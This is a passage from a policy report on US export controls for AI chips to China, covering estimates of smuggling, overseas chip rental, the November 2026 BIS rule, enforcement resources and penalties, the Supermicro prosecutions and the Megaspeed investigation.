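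These estimates cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 alone. SemiAnalysis's total would be consistent with Epoch's if smugglers moved between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

Epoch reused much of the CNAS method, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 also builds on the CNAS figure. The customs data are more independent and also point to smuggling worth billions of dollars. Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total through 2025 exceeded 300,000 H100 equivalents. That seems too confident, because the 90 percent range from its own case-based method starts at 180,000.

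### Foreign subsidiaries and the Sophgo order

BIS's May 2026 guidance implies that any unlicensed sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries during the confusion over the Diffusion Rule were unlawful, though some sellers may have acted in good faith. Because the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, it can fail to cover a company that Chinese customers finance or influence but don't own. For example, Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

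Huawei got around the controls earlier, at the manufacturing stage. After analysts found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor in October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, and it denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the list in January 2025, the same week it published the new duties for foundries.

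Using an intermediary did not make these sales lawful, because chips made for Huawei needed a license no matter who ordered them. The dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C also exceed the general limit on total processing performance (TPP), which is 4,800. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 of these processors that performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Each processor has two dies, so each die performs about 390 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 6,250.

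If all the dies that Huawei got this way, more than 2.9 million, ended up in working 910Cs, they would provide as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s. Huawei must have lost some in packaging, and it needed time and memory to use the rest. But even half of them would provide computing power close to Epoch's central estimate for all the finished chips smuggled through 2025.

### Renting chips abroad

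In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS thought of an export as sending hardware, software or technology abroad. A customer who rents a GPU sends it data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is.

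So Alibaba needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from an independent, non-Chinese company. The older restrictions on particular users and on military or weapons uses still applied.

A Chinese company can train a model as well on rented chips abroad as on chips in Shanghai, and it can usually download the finished weights. But renting leaves the United States more leverage than smuggling, because a data center operator can end a contract, while nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

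### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS now requires a license for chips going to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the center will give Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. The requirement also covers companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, and these companies' foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

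12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s, or about 333 B200s, without needing a license under this provision.

By the same calculation as before, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations and about 38 days to complete one of 10^24. The threshold therefore allows research and smaller commercial products but rules out training a leading model.

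BIS counts linked data centers together. Without this rule, an operator could spread 7,500 H100s over ten connected buildings and stay under the limit in each. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The license requirement still applies after the sale. An operator that bought chips to serve Malaysian customers needs a license to transfer them to Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it bought them secondhand. It also cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid the requirement by building American chips into a foreign product.

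Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not banned these rentals outright.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, because it considers them less of a threat. This exemption may be hard to police because the same GPUs can also be used to develop language models, so an operator would need to know what its customer was running. ByteDance, for instance, develops language models and runs some of the world's largest recommender systems.

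The other main changes are:

- **Five more countries.** The license requirement that now covers Malaysia, with its exemption for American-owned buyers, also applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
- **Foundries.** Foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted if its designer is in a place where these chips need a license. Read literally, this includes designers in Singapore and Malaysia as well as in China.
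- **The Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally repealed most of it, including the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for some chip manufacturing.

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The new rule does not cover this because the chips never leave the country.

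### Objections and first effects

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The bureau sees little sense in letting a Chinese company rent a large number of H100s in Malaysia if it may not own them there.

But that was the law for 17 years, and companies built data centers relying on it. Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS treats their past business as improper. They have a weaker case against the 90-day deadline, since a government can change its rules for the future, though three months is short for contracts that may run for years.

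The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A cloud provider with many locations has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese companies from the rest. Before he resigned, Jensen Huang lobbied for loose controls generally, for much the same commercial reasons he gave for selling H200s to China.

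The Commerce Department also seems to have had doubts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had spent months pushing for action on chip exports and that Commerce had stood in the way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded from the press release that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule.

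Nvidia responded within days by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). The halt goes further than the rule, which still lets sellers apply for licenses. It may be temporary, because Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

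Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Those operators apparently doubt that they will get licenses or do not want to wait for a decision. Their Chinese customers can legally keep using the chips until February, so it is too early to tell how much computing power they will lose. Some may get licenses, and others may move their work to American data centers.

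## Who enforces the controls, and do the penalties deter?

In July 2026 BIS had 299 enforcement positions to cover every kind of export it controls, from AI servers to aircraft parts. It had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. Its enforcement staff rely on companies to check their own customers, on foreign governments to let inspectors into warehouses, and on the Justice Department to prosecute.

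### From a shipping record to a court case

Many investigations start with the electronic reports that American exporters file on the contents, value and recipient of controlled shipments, which BIS and customs officers can search. Competitors and former employees also send tips. Companies report their own violations too, partly because BIS usually reduces the penalty if they do. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's audit office, found that companies had updated their compliance programs and were reporting possible violations, but had trouble with unclear rules.

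Suppose the records show a small trading company in Thailand buying 500 AI servers. BIS agents can ask the manufacturer and the shipper for orders, payments and serial numbers. They can also arrange an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are in the place the exporter declared and are being used for the declared purpose. An officer posted to an American embassy often makes the visit, with the host government's consent. BIS reported about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, for goods of all kinds.

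At the warehouse, the officer compares serial numbers with export reports. These reports list everything a buyer has received over time, which may differ from what it should have on site today. Inventory logs would show what should be there, but most buyers have no duty to keep them, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting even licensed buyers in China.

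If the servers are missing, BIS can add the buyer to the Entity List, seek a civil penalty or refer the case to the Justice Department. The FBI often joins criminal investigations, and Homeland Security officers can seize goods at the border. These steps take time; BIS began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company, in 2024 but did not request Nvidia's sales records until May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

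### When is the manufacturer liable?

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Many others pass through a server manufacturer, a large distributor and one or more small resellers before they reach a data center. If the last reseller sends them to China, each company's liability depends largely on what it knew.

A company that ships restricted chips straight to China without a license can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. But a company that sells to a reseller in a country where no license is needed breaks the law only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller will divert the chips. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the reseller will do so. Prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction have to prove that the defendant broke the law willfully.

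BIS tells sellers to look for "red flags", such as a buyer that won't say what the goods are for or whose business has no apparent use for them. A seller that sees one must ask questions and resolve the doubt before shipping. BIS also forbids "self-blinding", or avoiding information that might reveal a problem. If the Thai trading company had no data center and no contract with one, a manufacturer that knew this could not rely on a signed promise alone that the servers would stay in Thailand.

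If nothing looks suspicious, the manufacturer is generally not liable for what the reseller does later. The reseller is liable even if it is a foreign company that has never done business in the United States, because the goods remain under US jurisdiction wherever they go. BIS can fine such a company without another government's help, although collecting the money may be hard. To put the company's owner on trial, the Justice Department usually needs another country to arrest and extradite them, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan.

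Some members of Congress have criticized Nvidia for not stopping Chinese buyers from getting its chips through other countries. The knowledge standard gives a manufacturer some reason to leave awkward questions to its distributors. The ban on self-blinding only partly corrects this, because prosecutors must still show what the company avoided learning. But a manufacturer has no right to inspect the books of a reseller's customer in Bangkok, and if it were liable for every later sale, it might refuse to deal with small buyers.

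The November 2026 license requirement for Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries reduces the problem there, because BIS can ask who will use the chips before they ship.

### Money and staff

Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked Congress to more than double the enforcement unit.

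| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The new positions would include 290 agents and 57 people to work on leads and prosecutions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's enforcement problems on both outdated technology and a small budget, and they doubt that even $450 million would be enough.

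The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for fiscal 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Congress gave it $235 million. In March 2025, the White House also withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is enough to cover about five sixths of the increase BIS wanted, but the bill was not law in early December. The government was running on a stopgap measure due to expire on December 11, and agencies under such measures generally spend at the previous year's rate. A proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to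 the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. It includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department. BIS could therefore spend nearly half the fiscal year without the money for its new agents, while also enforcing the November rule.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Past returns support him. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and that its cases produced $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. But fines are a poor measure of success, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect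 none.

### What the law allows, and what companies have paid

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an AI server worth $400,000, the maximum is therefore $800,000. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting or receiving American goods.

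David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the fines were too low to deter violations. The law on weapons exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation, about three times the fixed maximum for violating the chip controls. The difference matters mainly for small shipments, because BIS can instead fine a violator twice the value of the shipment, which for a large shipment of AI servers is far more than either amount.

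Three settlements with large American companies show how widely the penalties can vary:

| Company | Conduct | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design software and hardware for a Chinese military university | About $45 million | About $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking tools for SMIC, sent through South Korea | About $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |

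Seagate kept supplying Huawei for about a year after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in August 2020. Its two main competitors had stopped, so it gained business by continuing. BIS fined Seagate an amount it estimated at more than twice the company's profit on the sales, and let it pay over five years. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so Seagate could keep exporting as long as it complied with the settlement.

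Cadence pleaded guilty to criminal charges, while Seagate and Applied Materials reached civil settlements with BIS. From 2015 to 2021, Cadence sold to the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List for its work on supercomputers linked to nuclear activities. The Congressional Research Service puts Cadence's combined penalties at about $213 million. The Justice Department's total was just over $140 million because the agencies credited some payments against each other.

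BIS imposed the maximum penalty on Applied Materials, twice the value of the goods. The company shipped the tools to its South Korean subsidiary and then to SMIC in 2021 and 2022. The penalty came about four years later.

Kessler describes a sharp change since President Biden left office. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. The Departments of Justice and Commerce call this an eighteen-fold increase "over the Biden administration", but the comparison uses only that administration's last year. The Seagate settlement alone came to $300 million in 2023. Annual totals depend heavily on whether one or two large cases end that year. The Applied Materials penalty is better evidence of a tougher approach, because BIS demanded the most the law allowed.

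### The smuggling prosecutions

The largest chip-smuggling case involves servers made by Supermicro. Federal prosecutors in New York announced the first charges in March 2026, accusing three people of conspiring to send the servers to China: Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that three men directed a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

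Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of replicas that didn't work, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. Security cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check whether the machines work, since serial number stickers can be moved from one machine to another.

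Only Sun has been convicted. He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. So is a fourth man, Sam Shao, a Chinese citizen whom prosecutors charged in December with using his companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that it is cooperating, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

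Other cases are much smaller. In Georgia, prosecutors charged three men over an alleged plan to send $170 million worth of servers to China through Thailand, according to The Washington Times. In Texas, a businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export.

In mid-November 2026 the government said it had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump took office. Some of them have not been tried. By comparison, the CNAS estimate for 2024 assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in China alone, most of them beyond the reach of American police.

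The prosecutions cover more of the trade when measured by value. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. At an assumed $25,000 each, those would be worth $16.5 billion. The New York, Georgia and Texas cases together involve about $2.8 billion, or 17 percent of that. The true share is probably lower, because some of the servers in these cases may never have reached China. Epoch also used known cases, including Supermicro's, to make its estimate, so the 17 percent figure is not an independent measure of how often smugglers are caught.

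Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has accused the administration of failing to enforce the chip controls. In July she invoked a legal power to demand its records, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026).

### When does breaking the rules pay?

For someone who cares only about money, a violation pays if:

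gain > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a company could make $100 million in illegal sales at a profit of $30 million, with a 10 percent chance of being caught. These numbers are invented, but the fines follow the ratios in the Seagate and Applied Materials settlements.

| Penalty if caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost | Does the violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 27 percent of sales | $27 million | $2.7 million | Yes |
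| Maximum fine, twice the sales | $200 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Maximum fine and a year without exports | $600 million | $60 million | No |

The last row assumes that the company earns $400 million a year from its lawful exports. For a large exporter, losing that business could cost far more than any fine. If the company expects BIS to impose the maximum fine, even a one-in-four chance of also losing a year's exports is enough to make the expected cost equal the gain:

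10% × ($200 million + 25% × $400 million) = $30 million

The risk of losing customers can deter companies in the same way. If a scandal would lose a company business worth $100 million in profit, that would also bring the expected cost to $30 million. But these threats deter only if companies believe them. BIS suspended Seagate's denial order, which spared the company's lawful business and left BIS able to punish further violations. But other exporters could reasonably conclude that BIS is reluctant to stop a major American company from exporting.

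Delay makes fines less effective. If the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $200 million fine five years away counts as only $124 million today. The chance of being caught would then have to be 24 percent, up from 15 percent, for the fine alone to deter the company.

The calculation also assumes that the company acts as a single decision-maker. But a salesperson may earn a commission on an illegal sale while the shareholders pay the fine. If the allegations about the staged warehouse are true, some people connected with Supermicro were working against its compliance department. Prison terms can deter such people when a fine on their employer would not.

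The black-market price of an eight-chip H200 server in China, about $850,000 in late October, gives a more realistic estimate of a smuggler's gain. A smuggler who buys 100 servers for $400,000 each and sells them at that price gains $45 million before paying middlemen. The maximum civil fine is twice the purchase value, or $80 million. With a 25 percent chance of being caught, the rate Epoch assumes, the expected fine is $20 million, so the smuggling is worthwhile in purely financial terms.

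The threat of prison adds to the expected penalty, but it should discourage small dealers more than the organizers of large schemes, because the gain grows with every server while prison sentences have a limit. For the expected penalty to match the gain, the smuggler with 100 servers would have to consider prison as bad as losing another $100 million, while a smuggler with two servers would have to consider it only as bad as losing $2 million.

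Enforcement can also raise the reward for smugglers who continue. If arrests make chips scarcer in China, the price goes up, and so does the profit on the next shipment. Enforcement can still help, since fewer chips may get through and Chinese developers pay more for each one. But BIS may need to keep increasing the risk to smugglers just to hold smuggling at the same level.

A smuggler who stays in China has little reason to fear an American prison, whatever the maximum sentence. Penalties can more often reach people at the companies that make, sell and ship the servers. Those companies may cut off a suspicious buyer long before a case gets to court, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after BIS asked for its records.

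## What does the Megaspeed investigation show?

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after BIS asked for its sales records, but later events make it less clear that enforcement succeeded, and several of those events are disputed. The American and Singaporean governments have each published an account, and journalists have added much more from unnamed sources. By early December 2026, the US government had announced no charges against Megaspeed itself.

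### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, places Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese customers. It has bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026).

Until November 2026, a company with no Chinese parent could generally do all of this without a license. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of more than this, such as servers that went on to China or a hidden buyer who needed a license.

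| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an inquiry | US government |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own inquiry | Singapore's government |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for sales records | US government |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US government, Nvidia |
| June 24, 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed | Both governments |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails BIS agents | Unnamed sources |
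| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports $787 million of new Nvidia chips | Malaysian trade records, reported by Bloomberg |
| November 5, 2026 | Treasury Secretary presses Commerce Secretary to list Megaspeed | Unnamed sources |
| November 17, 2026 | US government confirms a criminal investigation | US government |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS moves to put Megaspeed on the Entity List | BIS rule |

### Two governments investigating the same company

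According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department on November 17, Commerce opened its inquiry after its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose what the agents found.

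Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had given its account five days earlier, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police and customs officers had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere.

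For about four months, Singapore's police and BIS were both investigating Megaspeed over much the same issue. Singapore says it learned of the American interest only on June 24, the day of the inspection.

The American departments call the inspection an "enforcement action", while Singapore calls it a voluntary check. Both can be accurate, because BIS has no police powers in Singapore but can use what it learns from a voluntary visit. But a company that agrees to a visit may have time to prepare for it, as the alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest.

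Singaporean police took Alice Huang's passport that day and kept it for eight months. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed offenses related to the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they gave her a "stern warning" and barred her from returning to Singapore. They did not investigate her for espionage. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people is still open, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

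The police say they lacked records from Supermicro, which cooperated only to a limited extent. They asked American officials for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and say they received little. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated the complaint on November 24. "We did ask for some information," he said. "Not all of it was forthcoming" (Straits Times reporter Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

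American officials have not publicly answered the complaint in any detail. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed the case in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking. The Justice Department may have withheld records to protect its own case over Supermicro's servers, in which it announced the first charges in March 2026. If so, the secrecy hindered Singapore's investigation. Singapore was still waiting for evidence when it let Alice Huang leave, and she was the only one of the seven people under investigation whom it could question in person. Nobody outside the investigations can tell whether Supermicro's records would have changed that decision.

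### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case in August 2025. Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler instructed the agents to keep handling the case strictly by the book.

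Some officials nevertheless thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case. According to the Times, the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

Bloomberg reported that Teter also called Kessler in late summer to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after a call from Nvidia's lawyer, investigators were told to clear their contacts with the company through Kessler. Commerce has not said who gave that order.

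In their joint statement, the departments did not mention these contacts. They said they were responding partly to "inaccurate information" in the press, but did not identify the errors. They also said the Justice Department took over after the June inspection, which is consistent with the Times report, but the two accounts differ on why.

Lawyers often contact investigators for their clients, and Nvidia had been asked for records, so Teter had an ordinary reason to write. But he reportedly cited permission from the agents' superior, which is unusual. Kessler's bureau also decides whether Nvidia can sell chips to China, so he was overseeing an inquiry into one of Nvidia's customers while handling requests worth billions of dollars to the company. His reported reply to the agents is evidence that he did not interfere. The order to clear contacts through him is harder to interpret, because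 it could have protected the agents from lobbying or given a political appointee control over whom they questioned.

### The chips that arrived after the ban

Nvidia says it has refused to sell or ship anything to Megaspeed since June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department has allowed. But Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, according to trade records from a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

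The chips cost $787 million, or about $45,000 each. The GB300 is newer than the B200 and at least as powerful, so this shipment had the computing power of roughly 40,000 H100s or more. Under the same assumptions as before, that is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks.

The records do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban or that the chips reached China. Megaspeed could have bought the servers from a manufacturer or reseller, or ordered them before June. A company's "no sell" list is a private decision that other sellers have no legal duty to follow.

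Nvidia's explanations have also been inconsistent. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Around August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. But Megaspeed came under public scrutiny only in October 2025, four months after the June ban, so publicity does not easily explain the ban. BIS's request for records in May could. The source may have misremembered the conversation.

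More seriously, Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave American officials of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. At $25,000 each, the uncounted chips would be worth $1.25 billion.

Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia had told the US government that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

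An undercount does not prove deception, since Nvidia sells many chips to server makers and may not know where each one ends up. But if BIS had relied on the low count, its inspectors could have found every chip they expected and still missed 50,000 others that were somewhere else.

Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the press reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The company also says Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

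### Seventeen months to an Entity List decision

On November 5, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Commerce's reluctance to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Lutnick did not immediately commit to anything, according to two unnamed people cited in a CNN report that ChinaTechNews relayed in *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026).

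Bessent made the complaint publicly eight days later, saying in a television interview that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce did not immediately respond to Lotz. In the joint statement four days later, the departments praised "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick" but did not explain why Megaspeed was still unlisted.

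Bessent also said that Trump had made it very clear that China should not get any Nvidia chips "above H100s". Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides whether to list a company. Under BIS's regulations, the committee can add a company by majority vote, so State, Defense and Treasury could have outvoted Commerce if Treasury took part. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule. Officials have not disclosed whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November.

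BIS filed the rule 17 months after the inspection, on November 23. It listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of a "significant risk" of diversion, without finding that any had occurred. Sellers now need a license to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse.

Reuters reported that one of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

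BIS can list a company based on risk, so it did not have to wait for the criminal case to finish. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since June 2025. Commerce may have had other reasons to wait, such as keeping the company's cooperation or doubting the evidence, but it has not given any.

An earlier listing would have bound every seller, unlike Nvidia's private ban. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, shipping it the GB300s that November would have required a license. Bessent did not say when the other departments began to favor a listing, so this does not show that they were right about the timing. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires a license for such sales even to unlisted buyers in Malaysia, unless the buyers are American-owned.

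### Nvidia's chief executive and the inquiries in Congress

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The relationship matters for enforcement because Nvidia was supplying her company, and the board is investigating whether foreign intelligence targeted him.

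Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, the day BIS filed the Entity List rule, after Trump publicly called for his return. The board said it had heard from senior government officials and was confident his return posed no risk to national security. Its investigation continues.

No public evidence shows that Trump's support for Huang affected the criminal case. But Trump said of Huang, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong," while prosecutors and BIS agents, who work for Trump, were still investigating sales to a customer of Huang's company. A decision not to bring charges would now be harder to defend, even if the evidence justified it.

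Nvidia also has a new export control committee. The committee would need to see sales by Nvidia's partners, as well as Nvidia's own, to catch an error like the one in the Megaspeed count.

Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate, and Huang agreed to testify to the House behind closed doors, The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports. On December 1, Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, listed export controls among the subjects Congress had questioned Huang about. Lawmakers and states are asking whether Nvidia itself skirted the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.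 Lutnick could explain why the listing took so long, and Kessler could say what permission he gave Teter.

### What the evidence can support so far

The official accounts alone show that enforcement was slow and poorly coordinated. BIS opened its inquiry in 2024 but listed Megaspeed only in late November 2026, and the two governments still disagree about how much help Washington gave. These problems would matter even if all of Megaspeed's chips turned out to be in Malaysia, because a legitimate company would have spent more than a year under suspicion when a reliable inventory could have cleared it.

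The available evidence does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips, that Nvidia knew of any smuggling, or that Teter's emails changed the course of the investigation. The most specific official allegation is prosecutors' claim that Sam Shao, a fugitive in the Supermicro case, hid orders for Megaspeed. A court may never test that claim, but the trial of Wally Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder, could bring out some of the same evidence.

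The outcome will also affect estimates of smuggling, because Megaspeed and the Supermicro case dominate Epoch AI's list of known cases. Much of that list will need revising if investigators can match Megaspeed's serial numbers to working machines outside China. Otherwise, BIS will have to explain how so many chips disappeared from a company it had already inspected.

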